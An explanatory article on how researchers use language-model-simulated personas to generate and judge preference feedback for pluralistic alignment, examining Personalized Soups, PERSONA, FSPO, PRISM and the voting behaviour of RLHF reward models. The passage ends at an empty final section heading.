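# Synthetic Personas as a Source of Diverse Feedback in Pluralistic Alignment

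## Why did researchers turn to simulated people for feedback?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and pluralistic alignment is the branch that tries to make them serve people whose values and preferences differ. It deals mostly with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Developers shape these models with feedback from people who compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Recruiting many kinds of people takes money and time, so some researchers have had a language model stand in for them. They give the model a persona (a written description of a real or invented person), or just a stated preference, and it chooses between answers as such a person supposedly would.

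Four works are often discussed together on this topic, but only two, *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) and *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024), generate feedback from simulated people. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), usually called "the Roadmap", supplies definitions and a small experiment. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) trains small models on news and social media text from different communities. All four start from the same criticism of how developers ordinarily use feedback.

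### How one reward model handles disagreement

The ordinary method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with preference pairs: a person sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better one. From many such pairs the developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lays out the usual recipe, the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each answer as having a hidden strength and each human choice as a noisy reading of it. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a judge picks A is

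$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. In the last step the developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

Suppose ten people disagree about how strictly to bring up a teenager. Six prefer answer A (strict) and four prefer answer B (lenient). The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which reproduces the 60–40 split exactly. The minority can lose out in the last step, when the chatbot is trained towards higher-scoring answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal end point of this training as each answer's original probability, multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescaled so that the total is 1. The answer's score, or reward,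 is r, and β sets how hard the training pushes towards reward. If the chatbot began by giving A and B equally often, it would end up giving A 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10, where the four people who prefer B would almost never get it.

The chatbot's starting probabilities also matter. If it began with A at 99% and people preferred B by 60 to 40, the same formula at β = 1 would still leave A at about 98.5%. In the extreme case, which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls preference collapse, an answer that starts with zero probability stays there no matter what people think of it.

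With three or more candidate answers, the majority's favourite doesn't always win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning from people who differ follows the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the others. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators rank A first, C second and B last, while the other 45 rank C first, B second and A last. A majority prefers A to either rival, but A wins 55% of its comparisons and C wins 72.5%, so the reward model ranks C first. Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that Borda can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. They add that many developers first reduce each comparison to its majority vote. This step looks like data cleaning, but it changes the voting rule to one that counts head-to-head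 wins. A then ranks first, so the step can decide whose answer the chatbot gives.

Either way, the final score doesn't show that there were two camps. Sorensen and colleagues consider this the central fault of preference-based training. They argue that it treats variation between people as noise around one true preference, when the variation is itself information.

### What the Roadmap asks for

The Roadmap defines three ways a model could be pluralistic. A survey question asking whether divorce is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, or not a moral issue can illustrate all three.

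Under Overton pluralism, the model gives the whole range of reasonable answers, so it would set out all three positions and who tends to hold them. The name comes from the "Overton window" of political science, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. The Roadmap counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Someone has to draw that line, and the Roadmap acknowledges that a badly drawn window produces false balance.

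Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully reflects a particular perspective on request. If a user asks how a conservative Catholic might see divorce, the model should answer from that standpoint without reverting to its default view. This form of pluralism is the closest to persona prompting.

Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as people in a particular population do, and the developer must specify that population in advance. If 50% of a country's respondents call divorce acceptable, 30% call it unacceptable and 20% say it is not a moral issue (invented figures), the model should give those answers in the same proportions when asked many times. A harmful opinion that many people hold will also appear often, unless something like an Overton window filters it out. The authors don't expect one model to satisfy all three definitions, and they think each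 suits different uses.

The Roadmap also describes how to test for pluralism, and one of its proposals leads more or less directly to the question of simulated people. In a jury-pluralistic benchmark, each member of a chosen jury has a juror function $j_i(x, y)$, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns the score that this person would give. A welfare function then combines the scores into one number. The Roadmap offers a family of these, with a parameter α, zero or larger, that sets how much the benchmark dislikes inequality between jurors. If the n jurors give an answer the scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, its welfare is

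$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{s_1^{1-\alpha} + s_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + s_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} \text{ for } \alpha \ne 1, \qquad w_1 = (s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n)^{1/n}$$

This is the ordinary mean at α = 0 and the geometric mean at α = 1, and it approaches the lowest score on the jury as α goes to infinity. Suppose three jurors score answer A 9, 9 and 1, and score answer B 5, 5 and 5.

| α | Answer A (9, 9, 1) | Answer B (5, 5, 5) | Preferred |
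|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 6.33 | 5 | A |
| 0.5 | 5.44 | 5 | A |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 4.33 | 5 | B |
| 2 | 2.45 | 5 | B |
| ∞ (minimum) | 1 | 5 | B |

The ranking flips at an α of about 0.7. Data about the jurors can't determine which α is right, because how much one unhappy person should count is a moral choice. The advantage over plain RLHF is that this choice is explicit, so people can debate it. The method assumes that one juror's 9 means the same as another's, though the authors acknowledge that reported scores may not share a scale. If the third juror is a harsh marker who gives a 1 to anything mildly annoying, a high α gives that juror a veto.

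### Who fills the jury box?

A benchmark like this needs a juror function for every jury member and scores for answers that no juror has read. Sorensen and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each person, or estimating each person's scores from a statement they wrote, but warn that precise estimates may take a lot of data. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same obstacle, since one user seldom interacts with a system often enough for it to learn much about them. Both papers mention grouping similar people, for instance by nationality, as a remedy.

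The Roadmap doesn't propose synthetic personas. It accepts that computed juror functions may be necessary for training, but says that human annotators should ideally validate the results in evaluation, and it asks for human-centred evaluation whenever possible. It mentions simulating populations and piloting surveys only as uses for a distributionally pluralistic model once it exists. It also warns that if the attributes used to steer a model are too broad, the model risks stereotyping people or flattening their views. That warning is in tension with the suggestion to pool jurors by nationality, because grouping people saves data by ignoring some of the ways they differ. A persona made of a few demographic labels ignores such differences too.

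### Models that had already narrowed

The Roadmap's experiment gives another reason for caution. The paper hypothesized that alignment training makes a model's answers less varied. A language model first learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, and when internet users answer a question in different ways, the best prediction reproduces the mix. The model is then trained towards a reward, which it can maximize without reproducing that mix.

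To check, they used 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of cross-national opinion surveys, that both American and Japanese respondents had answered. They averaged the probability a model gave to each answer option over five prompts, then compared the result with the human shares using Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, was 0.37 from the American answers before alignment training and 0.53 after. The distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The Japanese and American answers are 0.26 apart, so the aligned Llama model was about twice as far from Americans as Japanese people are.

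Much of this is loss of spread. Entropy, which is low when nearly all the probability sits on one option, averaged 0.99 for the American answers, 1.19 for the original Llama 2 13B and 0.51 for the aligned version. The original was therefore somewhat too scattered and the aligned one far too concentrated. The authors also shuffled the models' answer labels at random, which keeps the spread but destroys the content. The shuffled original's distance from the American answers was 0.51, slightly better than that of the aligned model with its labels in the right order. The comparison is rather damning for the aligned model, but it also shows how much this kind of distance favors a model just for spreading its probability across the options.

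These 2024 results come from multiple-choice questions put to models that are now old. GPT-3 showed the opposite result on a personality questionnaire, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44, though the authors were unsure how its two versions were related. Some of the "aligned" models had only learned to follow instructions from examples, without RLHF, so the experiment can't show that RLHF itself caused the narrowing.

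Simulation has the same problem because the models that play a persona well have generally been through this training. When designing PERSONA, Castricato and colleagues found that all the strong openly available models had already undergone heavy RLHF, and they worried that frontier models might not represent the full range of views in a population. However, the Roadmap tested models' default answers, with no persona in the prompt. A model with a narrow range of default answers could still change them properly when told whom to represent.

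*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the Roadmap, provides newer and more direct evidence on that possibility. The researchers gave models a task description and a few examples, often one person's earlier answers, and tested how well the models predicted the next answer. They compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. The drop was often small. On individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, for example, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%. But its average loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the tuned model was much more confident in its wrong guesses. On eight datasets that measure general abilities, by contrast, tuning helped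 more often than it hurt.

Two of the seven improvements came on predicting which chatbot answer a particular person would prefer, which is nearly the job of a simulated annotator. *Spectrum Tuning* notes that this task is close to what developers train chat models for. The case against using such models as stand-ins for people is therefore weaker for preference labels than for opinion surveys, at least for these fairly small models. As a remedy, the paper proposes training the original model on a large collection of tasks with many valid answers. On tasks outside the training set, the resulting model mostly matched the original at adapting to new examples, and sometimes beat it.

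### The human alternative

Meanwhile, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) were asking people for feedback. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI model to behave. They then talked to the models about anything they liked, something that reflected their values, or something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" before continuing the conversation with their favourite. For Britain and the United States, the team recruited samples that roughly matched the census.

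PRISM illustrated the problem with averaging people's preferences. In the American sample, even the best single model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others picked at random. PRISM also simulated letting different groups choose one model for everybody. When 100 white participants chose, average satisfaction across the population was slightly higher than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. A higher average can therefore hide harm to the people pluralistic alignment is supposed to serve.

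The dataset has its own limitations. Everyone in it speaks English and works through an online platform, and the sample skews white, Western and educated. Letting people choose their own topics made the conversations realistic but controlled comparison harder.

Kirk and colleagues write that the complexity and cost of collecting feedback push researchers towards scraping preferences from websites or simulating humans with language models. Participants in their study earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average. Pay therefore came to roughly £16,000 for 68,371 rated answers, or about 23 pence each. Platform fees and the researchers' own time were extra and may well have cost more than the pay. At the same rate, the 317,200 preference pairs in PERSONA would have cost about £73,000 in pay. That is a lot for a university group but very little for a large AI company, so expense explains some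 of the turn to simulation but probably not all of it.

### What each group needed

Jang and colleagues give the reason that best fits the cost argument. They wanted to train models for conflicting preferences, such as concise or thorough answers, and needed many pairwise labels under each preference. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, supply the labels for 10,000 prompts, and they cite earlier work that simulated annotators the same way. They gave GPT-4 a one-sentence preference and no biography. The paper dates from October 2023, before both the Roadmap and PRISM, so it can't have been a response to either. The Roadmap cites it as one promising way to steer a model between objectives.

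PERSONA used simulated people to make feedback repeatable. Castricato and colleagues praise PRISM and reuse its prompts, but they point out that its ratings come from real respondents, who can't be called back each time a new model appears. PRISM records what people thought of particular answers in late 2023. A model released a year later writes different answers, which no one in the dataset has rated. Simulated people can judge any answer at any time, so two research groups can test two methods on the same simulated population. More money would not have solved this problem unless it kept 1,500 people on call for years. Repeatability is a better argument for simulation than low cost, provided that the simulated people resemble real ones and that the model simulating them remains available and unchanged.

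*Modular Pluralism* addresses the difficulty of retraining language models. Many of the most popular models are closed, so outsiders can send them prompts but can't retrain them, which rules out most methods for making a model more pluralistic. Retraining is also expensive when someone finds, after release, that a model represents some community badly. *Modular Pluralism* avoids both problems by using small add-on models, each trained on one community's text. A developer can add another without changing the main model, and the method doesn't require simulated raters.

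The four works share a theme, and three of them also have people or institutions in common, which helps explain why readers group the four together. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, is an author of both the Roadmap and *Personalized Soups*. *Modular Pluralism*, like much of the Roadmap, comes largely from the University of Washington. It acknowledges two of the same research grants and uses the Roadmap's three definitions as its targets. PERSONA comes from Stanford University and the company SynthLabs, and shares no authors with the Roadmap.

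## Does training on simulated preferences satisfy real users?

Each simulated user in *Personalized Soups* is a set of three short preferences about how an answer should read, with no biography. Jang and colleagues wrote six of these preferences, in three opposed pairs.

| | One preference | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school student could easily understand it | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
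| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with no background missing |
| Style | Friendly, witty and funny | Unfriendly |

Each user has one preference from each row, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible users. The preferences concern only style and difficulty, so a system could satisfy all eight users without addressing their values.

### From six preferences to a model for each user

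The researchers started with Tulu 7B, a small open model that already followed instructions. For each of the 10,000 prompts, a larger version of Tulu wrote two answers meant to satisfy one preference, and GPT-4 chose the one that satisfied it better. The researchers then added a neutral answer and a negative one, and trained a reward model for each preference on four comparisons per prompt. GPT-4 decided only the comparison between the two good answers. The other three had fixed results (good over neutral, good over negative, and neutral over negative), so they involved no judging and relied on the larger model having written what it was supposed to write.

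Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train six copies of Tulu 7B, each to please the reward model for a single preference. To serve a user, the system averages the parameters of the three matching copies (the numbers inside a model that determine what it does):

$$\theta = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + w_3\theta_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

Here θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the parameters of the three copies, and the weights set how much each preference counts. If a parameter is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the three copies and the weights are equal, it becomes 0.5 in the merged model. The merging happens when the user makes a request, so nobody has to train a model for that combination. Averaging parameters isn't guaranteed to combine what the models learned, but earlier research had found that it often does.

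Training one model per preference is meant to reduce the number of models needed. With k opposed pairs of preferences, there are $2^k$ possible users but only 2k preferences to train for. The difference is small for three pairs (six models for eight users) and very large for ten (20 models for 1,024 users). To illustrate this, Jang and colleagues added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, which made 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations that eight models could cover.

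The main rival in the paper, Prompted-MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning), instead trains one model on every combination, with the user's three preferences written into the prompt and the average of three reward scores as the target. Adding the two new styles required retraining it on all 16 combinations, whereas *Personalized Soups* needed only two new models. GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 59% of the decided comparisons across the 16 combinations, but no human judges checked that result.

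### GPT-4 and the crowdworkers pick different winners

The main test used 50 everyday prompts, such as a request to explain the disease sarcoidosis or a question about when brewers add hops. For each of the eight users, a judge compared two methods' answers on each of the user's three preferences. A win counted 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the method with the higher total won the comparison. A method's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it won, excluding ties. GPT-4 judged all 50 prompts for every user, and 24 crowdworkers judged 30 prompts for every user. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five.

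| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Crowdworkers as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no preferences given | 44.04% | 42.36% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57% | 46.71% |
| Preferences in the prompt, no training | 51.68% | 44.74% |
| Imitating the answers GPT-4 chose | 52.99% | 52.20% |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.49% | 58.70% |
| *Personalized Soups* | 55.23% | 55.29% |

GPT-4 ranked *Personalized Soups* first, while the crowdworkers ranked Prompted-MORL first. *Personalized Soups* won 53.04% of direct comparisons between the two when GPT-4 judged and 43.79% when the crowdworkers judged. Jang and colleagues point out the discrepancy but don't explain it. Both methods learned from GPT-4's labels, so any tendency by GPT-4 to favor models trained on its own labels wouldn't explain the disagreement, though it could help explain a general bias towards the trained models.

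Chance may partly explain these results. The crowdworkers gave Prompted-MORL 86 wins and *Personalized Soups* 67, with 87 ties. If the two methods were equally good and all the verdicts independent, a split at least that uneven would turn up about one time in seven, and one at least as uneven as GPT-4's 174 to 154 about three times in ten. Neither set of verdicts is strong evidence about which method is better. The human averages are also uncertain, because the counts in the paper's appendix don't reproduce all of them. Recalculated from those counts, Prompted-MORL averages 57.2% and *Personalized Soups* 54.2%, while simply imitating the answers GPT-4 chose averages 57.5%, marginally ahead of both.

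Both judges do support a coarser conclusion, that training for the stated preferences satisfies them better than ordinary RLHF does. This evidence is slightly weakened because the researchers used the same 50 prompts to decide which version of each trained model to keep. A simulated judge that can identify the better group of methods may still be useless for choosing between two methods that perform similarly, which is what researchers often want it for.

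The crowdworkers were almost certainly judging how well an answer fitted somebody else's stated preference. The paper's account of the evaluation doesn't include their instructions, but it sorts every human verdict under one of the eight assigned combinations. Someone who likes friendly answers can still say which of two is more unfriendly. The experiment therefore compares how GPT-4 and people apply the same instructions, and doesn't show whether any of these people would have wanted the answers for themselves.

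The three criteria don't measure whether an answer is true, either. In one of the paper's examples, a merged model answers whether a banana is a fruit or a herb in a style meant to be elementary, informative and sassy. Its reply includes the claim that the ancient Greeks and Romans sent bananas along with their love letters. Jang and colleagues checked general helpfulness separately by having GPT-4 choose between answers without giving it any personal preference. Ordinary RLHF did best. *Personalized Soups* was roughly level with the original model, so personalizing gave up the gain in helpfulness that RLHF would have brought.

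Another limitation, acknowledged in the paper, is that the preferences were fixed in advance. Real people may want things that aren't on the list, and may change their minds. Merging means that adding a preference takes less training, but someone still has to notice that it's missing, write it down and train another model.

### Disagreement by design

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, later used the *Personalized Soups* data to compare ways of building personalized reward models, and their analysis shows how artificial the data is. They treated its six preferences as six users. At least one user disagreed with the others on every pair of answers, and at least 30% of users went against the majority on 98% of pairs. When five human annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts, at least one disagreed with the others on 49% of pairs, and at least 30% went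 against the majority on 27%. The simulated users are also perfectly consistent, whereas real people sometimes change their answers when asked again.

Both the benefit and the harm of personalizing reward models have depended heavily on how much disagreement designers put into the simulated data. In the *Personalized Soups* data, the majority's choice matches any given user's choice only 51% to 59% of the time. A reward model that learns the majority view is therefore barely better than guessing, which helps personalized methods look good. In the Reddit data the match is 81% to 87%, and personalization gained much less. Dong and colleagues also took a reward model that already scored well on tests of safety and reasoning and tuned it to individual users. Its scores on those tests fell by as much as 20% across their datasets, but hardly moved on the Reddit data. They tested only reward models,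 so a chatbot trained with them might lose more or less.

### Learning a person from a few choices

*Personalized Soups* has users pick their preferences from a menu. In *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization), Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) instead tried to infer what a person wants from a handful of their choices. Chelsea Finn worked on both FSPO and PERSONA.

The method treats each user as a separate small learning problem. At each training step, the researchers pick a simulated user and put a few of that user's labelled pairs, usually eight, into the model's prompt. They add a new question with two possible answers, and train the model to favor the answer that this user prefers. The user changes from step to step, so the model can't succeed by learning one set of tastes. It has to learn how to work out someone's tastes from the examples in front of it. In the main version, the quantity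 that training makes as small as possible is

$$L = (h - \tau)^2, \qquad h = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, D)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x, D)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x, D)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x, D)}$$

where x is the new question, D is the user's earlier choices, $y_w$ is the answer the user prefers and $y_l$ the other one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage. So h measures how far training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and τ is a target that the researchers set. Having a target stops the model from widening the gap forever.

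Once trained, the model adapts to a new person using a few pairs they label, with no further training. Eight choices between two options can distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256 kinds of user, so the model can only roughly estimate anyone's preferences.

In an optional extra step, the model writes a description of the user before it answers. On the most general of the paper's three tasks, which covers everyday questions, this raised the win rate against the original model from 82.6% to 90.3%. A model given the user's full description scored 90.9%. A paragraph can hold nearly everything worth knowing about these simulated users because each one is defined only by a paragraph.

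Singh and colleagues use an idea from robotics to argue that training on simulated preferences should carry over to real people. Engineers often train a robot in many simulated environments with randomly varied properties, hoping that the real world will fall somewhere within the range. No single environment has to be accurate for this to work. By the same logic, FSPO's personas don't need to represent any real population, as long as they vary enough to teach the model how to adapt. A simulated jury has to meet a much stricter requirement, because its members must judge as particular people would.

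Making a small Llama model's sampling more random only reduced the average similarity of its answers from 0.96 to 0.94, where 1 means identical. Asking for several viewpoints first, then writing an answer from each with a mix of models, reduced it to 0.71. Unlike Jang and colleagues, the team also regenerated data when the simulated users disagreed too much. They had GPT-4o label every pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and discarded pairs where the order changed the label.

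### Filling in a thin persona

The researchers built each of the 1,500 personas in the everyday-questions task from an age, a gender and a location. These first drafts often lacked the detail needed to tell which of two answers a persona would prefer. In the conference version of the paper, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals, traditional dress and telling stories about her family's heritage. She asks how to start a career in digital marketing, but nothing in her description indicates whether she would prefer the answer that suggests freelancing for small businesses and non-profits or the one that suggests building her own website.

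In such cases the researchers told a model like GPT-4o to pick an answer at random and add a detail to the persona that would justify the choice. The woman was given a preference for "hands-on experiences and connecting with local communities". After many rounds, the model relabelled all the persona's pairs using the finished description.

The refinement made GPT-4o's labels much more consistent. Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o label the same pairs repeatedly and measured the entropy of its labels, which is 0 if the label never changes and 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms) if both labels are equally likely. Entropy averaged 0.64 before the refinement and 0.13 after. For a single pair, those values would correspond to splits of roughly 66–34 and 97–3. But this measures only consistency, and a persona that produces the same label every time can still be wrong about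 what an actual 22-year-old would choose.

The authors argue that the random choices reduce stereotyping. If a coin decides that the woman likes hands-on work, the preference can't come from the model's assumptions about young Asian women. In principle, the process can give any persona any pattern of preferences, including ones the model would otherwise be unlikely to give someone like her. They add that asking for several viewpoints on each question makes the answers less predictable.

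This seems right for the details that the coin decides, but the model still decides many others. The coin is used only when the model judges a description insufficient. When the model instead infers a preference from someone's age or country, the stereotype goes into the label. The model also drafts the persona before any coin is flipped, and the published examples suggest that these drafts may be stereotyped too. One is a Swiss financial analyst who enjoys the tranquility of the countryside. Separate coin flips also ignore how real preferences go together. Someone who hates crowds probably won't want a festival or a nightclub, but the coin can still assign those preferences unless details already added to the description rule them out. This may not matter much for training a model to adapt, but it would matter a lot if anyone used these personas to estimate what a population wants.

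### What happened when real people judged

FSPO's human study tests real users' satisfaction more directly than the *Personalized Soups* test did, because participants judged answers by their own preferences. The team recruited 50 people online, balanced by gender and continent. For each of nine questions, participants chose between two answers, and the model used these choices to adapt to them. They then chose between a personalized and a non-personalized answer to each of 11 new questions. The researchers matched the answers for length, formatting and number of viewpoints so that these wouldn't sway the choice.

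People preferred the personalized answer 68.2% of the time against the original model, and 72.3% of the time against a model trained to imitate answers from the same dataset. The paper rounds this to 70% and reports 87% for synthetic users, but the 87% is an average over three tasks. On the task that people also judged, the synthetic figure was 82.6%, so the win rate against the original model was about 14 percentage points lower with real people. It was still well above 50%, which is the best evidence in either paper that training on simulated preferences can produce answers real people like.

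The human study can't show how much of that result comes from personalization and how much from generally better answers. It didn't compare FSPO with a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences, or with a version of FSPO given a stranger's choices. In tests with synthetic users, a pooled model with no information about the individual user beat the original model 72.4% of the time. FSPO beat the original 82.6% of the time when given eight of the user's choices, but only 72.1% when given four. Much of FSPO's advantage in simulation was therefore a general improvement in the answers, and the same may be true of the human result.

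An appendix uses human ratings from PRISM to compare FSPO with pooled training. FSPO correctly predicted which of two answers a participant had preferred 82.8% of the time, against 61.7% for the pooled method. This large gap favors personalization, but the test involved only predicting choices, and nobody judged new answers. Because it used real people's ratings, it is evidence for the learning method but not for or against the synthetic personas.

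A model that predicts people's choices well may not give answers they like much better. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk to models trained on their earlier ratings with a different personalization method. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the personalized model 5.8 points above a generic one, but they also rated a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings 4.3 points above the generic one.

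Singh and colleagues left value-laden questions out of their main experiments and concentrated on recommendations, such as a good podcast or what to do on a weekend in San Francisco. They reasoned that amplifying someone's biases about travel is fairly harmless, while doing the same with politics might not be. They describe some of PRISM's prompts as ethically troubling, including one that asks who is right in the war between Israel and Hamas. The precaution is sensible, but it means that the 70% comes from questions of taste, where pluralistic alignment is easiest, while PERSONA covers the questions about values.

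## How does PERSONA build its synthetic people, and what did its human check test?

One of PERSONA's synthetic people is a 73-year-old woman of Filipino ancestry, a naturalized US citizen who retired from a managerial job. She is married, Christian and a Democrat, with a bachelor's degree and an income of $178,900. She is extremely high on extraversion and low on agreeableness, loves gardening, and often talks with her hands. Castricato and colleagues describe their personas with 33 attributes from several quite different sources.

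### From census record to character

PERSONA starts with individual responses to the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau publishes in anonymized form. These records show which characteristics occur together in one person, such as being over 70 and having been born in the Philippines, whereas ordinary census tables mostly give a separate total for each.

The researchers built profiles from attributes drawn from these records and used GPT-4 to check whether each profile made sense. GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of them. This kind of check catches errors such as a child with a six-figure salary, but it also makes the set of personas depend on GPT-4's judgments of who is plausible. Castricato and colleagues don't describe the rejected profiles. Some may have been merely unusual, and a test of pluralism needs to include unusual people.

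The survey doesn't cover personality, religion or party, so the researchers added them. They sampled scores for the Big Five personality traits using the frequencies from a standard questionnaire, and took core values, quirks and mannerisms from a list they compiled by hand. GPT-4 wrote the open-ended parts, such as the woman's lifestyle, because the researchers had found it hard to write rules that produced details consistent with the rest of a profile.

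The finished population closely matches the census on the characteristics the paper compares. Most such work takes less care over this. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 persona studies, including PERSONA, and found that only 35% discussed how representative their personas were. But a population can have the right mix of ages, races and incomes and still hold different opinions from the real population. The other profile in the paper's appendix, a 10-year-old girl described as "too young to have political views", also supplies preferences on controversial questions.

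### A preference that nobody expressed

The questions come from PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots. Castricato and colleagues removed prompts that lacked a question mark or had fewer than five words, then had GPT-4 discard those unlikely to divide opinion. This left 3,868 of the 8,011 prompts, and they set aside 868 of those for testing. In PRISM, people chose their own topics, so topics correlate with people's backgrounds. PERSONA pairs prompts with personas at random to keep a model from learning which group usually raises a topic and adopting that group's opinion.

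For each pairing of a persona with a question, GPT-4 answers the question without seeing the profile, as if for an average user. It then criticizes this answer from the persona's point of view and rewrites it to suit the persona, without mentioning the persona's attributes. The dataset records the rewrite as the answer the persona prefers. Each persona has 150 pairs of answers on training prompts and 50 on reserved prompts, for a total of 1,586 × 200 = 317,200 pairs. Castricato and colleagues released a smaller set of files in 2024, with about 1,000 personas and 200,000 pairs.

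The label is therefore an assumption about what the persona would choose. To check it, the researchers had a model play the persona and choose between the two answers, and it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. The paper names GPT-4 as its evaluator. GPT-4 had also helped write the profile and select the question, and had written both answers, so the 96% mostly shows that it can identify the answer it had tailored to the persona. Castricato and colleagues used one model throughout so that differences between answers would reflect the persona rather than the skill of different models, and so that later evaluations would use the same source of preferences as the data.

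It may not even show that much, because the two answers probably also differ in length. The critique instructions describe the persona as preferring short answers and include the sentence "If you give a long suggestion, they will hate it." The rewrite instructions require fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than the original. These instructions apply to every persona, including the talkative retired manager. If GPT-4 followed them, anyone could reproduce all the labels by picking the shorter answer, without reading the profile or the question.

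This is an inference from the prompts, as the paper doesn't report how often the rewrites were shorter. The researchers may have added the rule because rewrites tend to run longer than the originals and model judges often favor longer answers. But since the rule always pushes toward shorter rewrites, a reward model trained on these pairs could score well on the test pairs just by learning to rate shorter answers higher.

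Fixing the length wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because the rewrite wins in every pair and a model could also learn to pick rewrites regardless of the persona. A harder test would pair the answer rewritten for the retired manager with the one rewritten for the 10-year-old, and ask which each persona prefers. Both answers would be short rewrites, so the right choice would depend on the persona.

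### Two impersonations of the same person

Castricato and colleagues also compared the models with people. They recruited 80 participants online and showed each of them one of 20 personas, with four participants per persona. For each of ten questions, participants chose between two answers and explained their choice. The researchers then compared the majority choice of three participants per persona, keeping the fourth as a spare, with the choices of models playing the same persona.

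They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two raters would get by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater picks each option. GPT-4's kappas with the human participants were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If both raters pick each option half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5, and these values mean that they agreed on 80% to 90% of questions:

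$$\frac{0.8 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.6, \qquad \frac{0.9 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.8$$

If each rater chose the same one of the two options 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.6 would require about 93% agreement. Kappa is also imprecise with few questions. Each persona has ten, so if the raters use both options equally often, changing one answer moves kappa by 0.2, the full width of the reported range.

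The preprint is inconsistent about how GPT-4 compares with other models. One passage describes its agreement as high, but the next ranks Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large above it. A caption lists Llama both among the models with the highest agreement and among those with relatively low accuracy. The 0.6 to 0.8 figure is therefore better evidence that a capable model can do this task than that GPT-4 does it best.

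Participants were told to answer as the persona, choosing what that person would prefer, "not based on your personal preferences", and were warned that the person might not exist. They didn't have to resemble the persona. A 25-year-old man could have answered for a 73-year-old woman based on his beliefs about retired Filipino Americans. If GPT-4 had learned the same beliefs from its training text, its answer would match his even if most real women of that description would choose the other answer.

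The answers may also have made agreement easy. The researchers prepared the questions with the same kind of persona-specific rewriting as for the dataset, so one of the two answers had probably been tailored to the persona. Spotting the tailored answer takes less insight than predicting which of two equally suitable answers someone would like.

The study shows that GPT-4 interprets a profile much as people do, which a simulated annotator must do to be useful. Testing whether it predicts real preferences would have required recruiting people who fit the profiles and asking them what they preferred. FSPO's human study did ask participants for their own preferences, but it tested a trained chatbot rather than the personas used to train it.

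Castricato and colleagues conclude that role-playing models can be a realistic way to test alignment methods without human participants. The description of SynthLabs' *Synthetic-Personas*, the published set of profiles, goes further, reporting a "strong correlation" with real human preferences and expressing the hope that the data can stand in for them. The human study doesn't support this, because it didn't collect any participant's own preferences.

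### What the benchmark rewards

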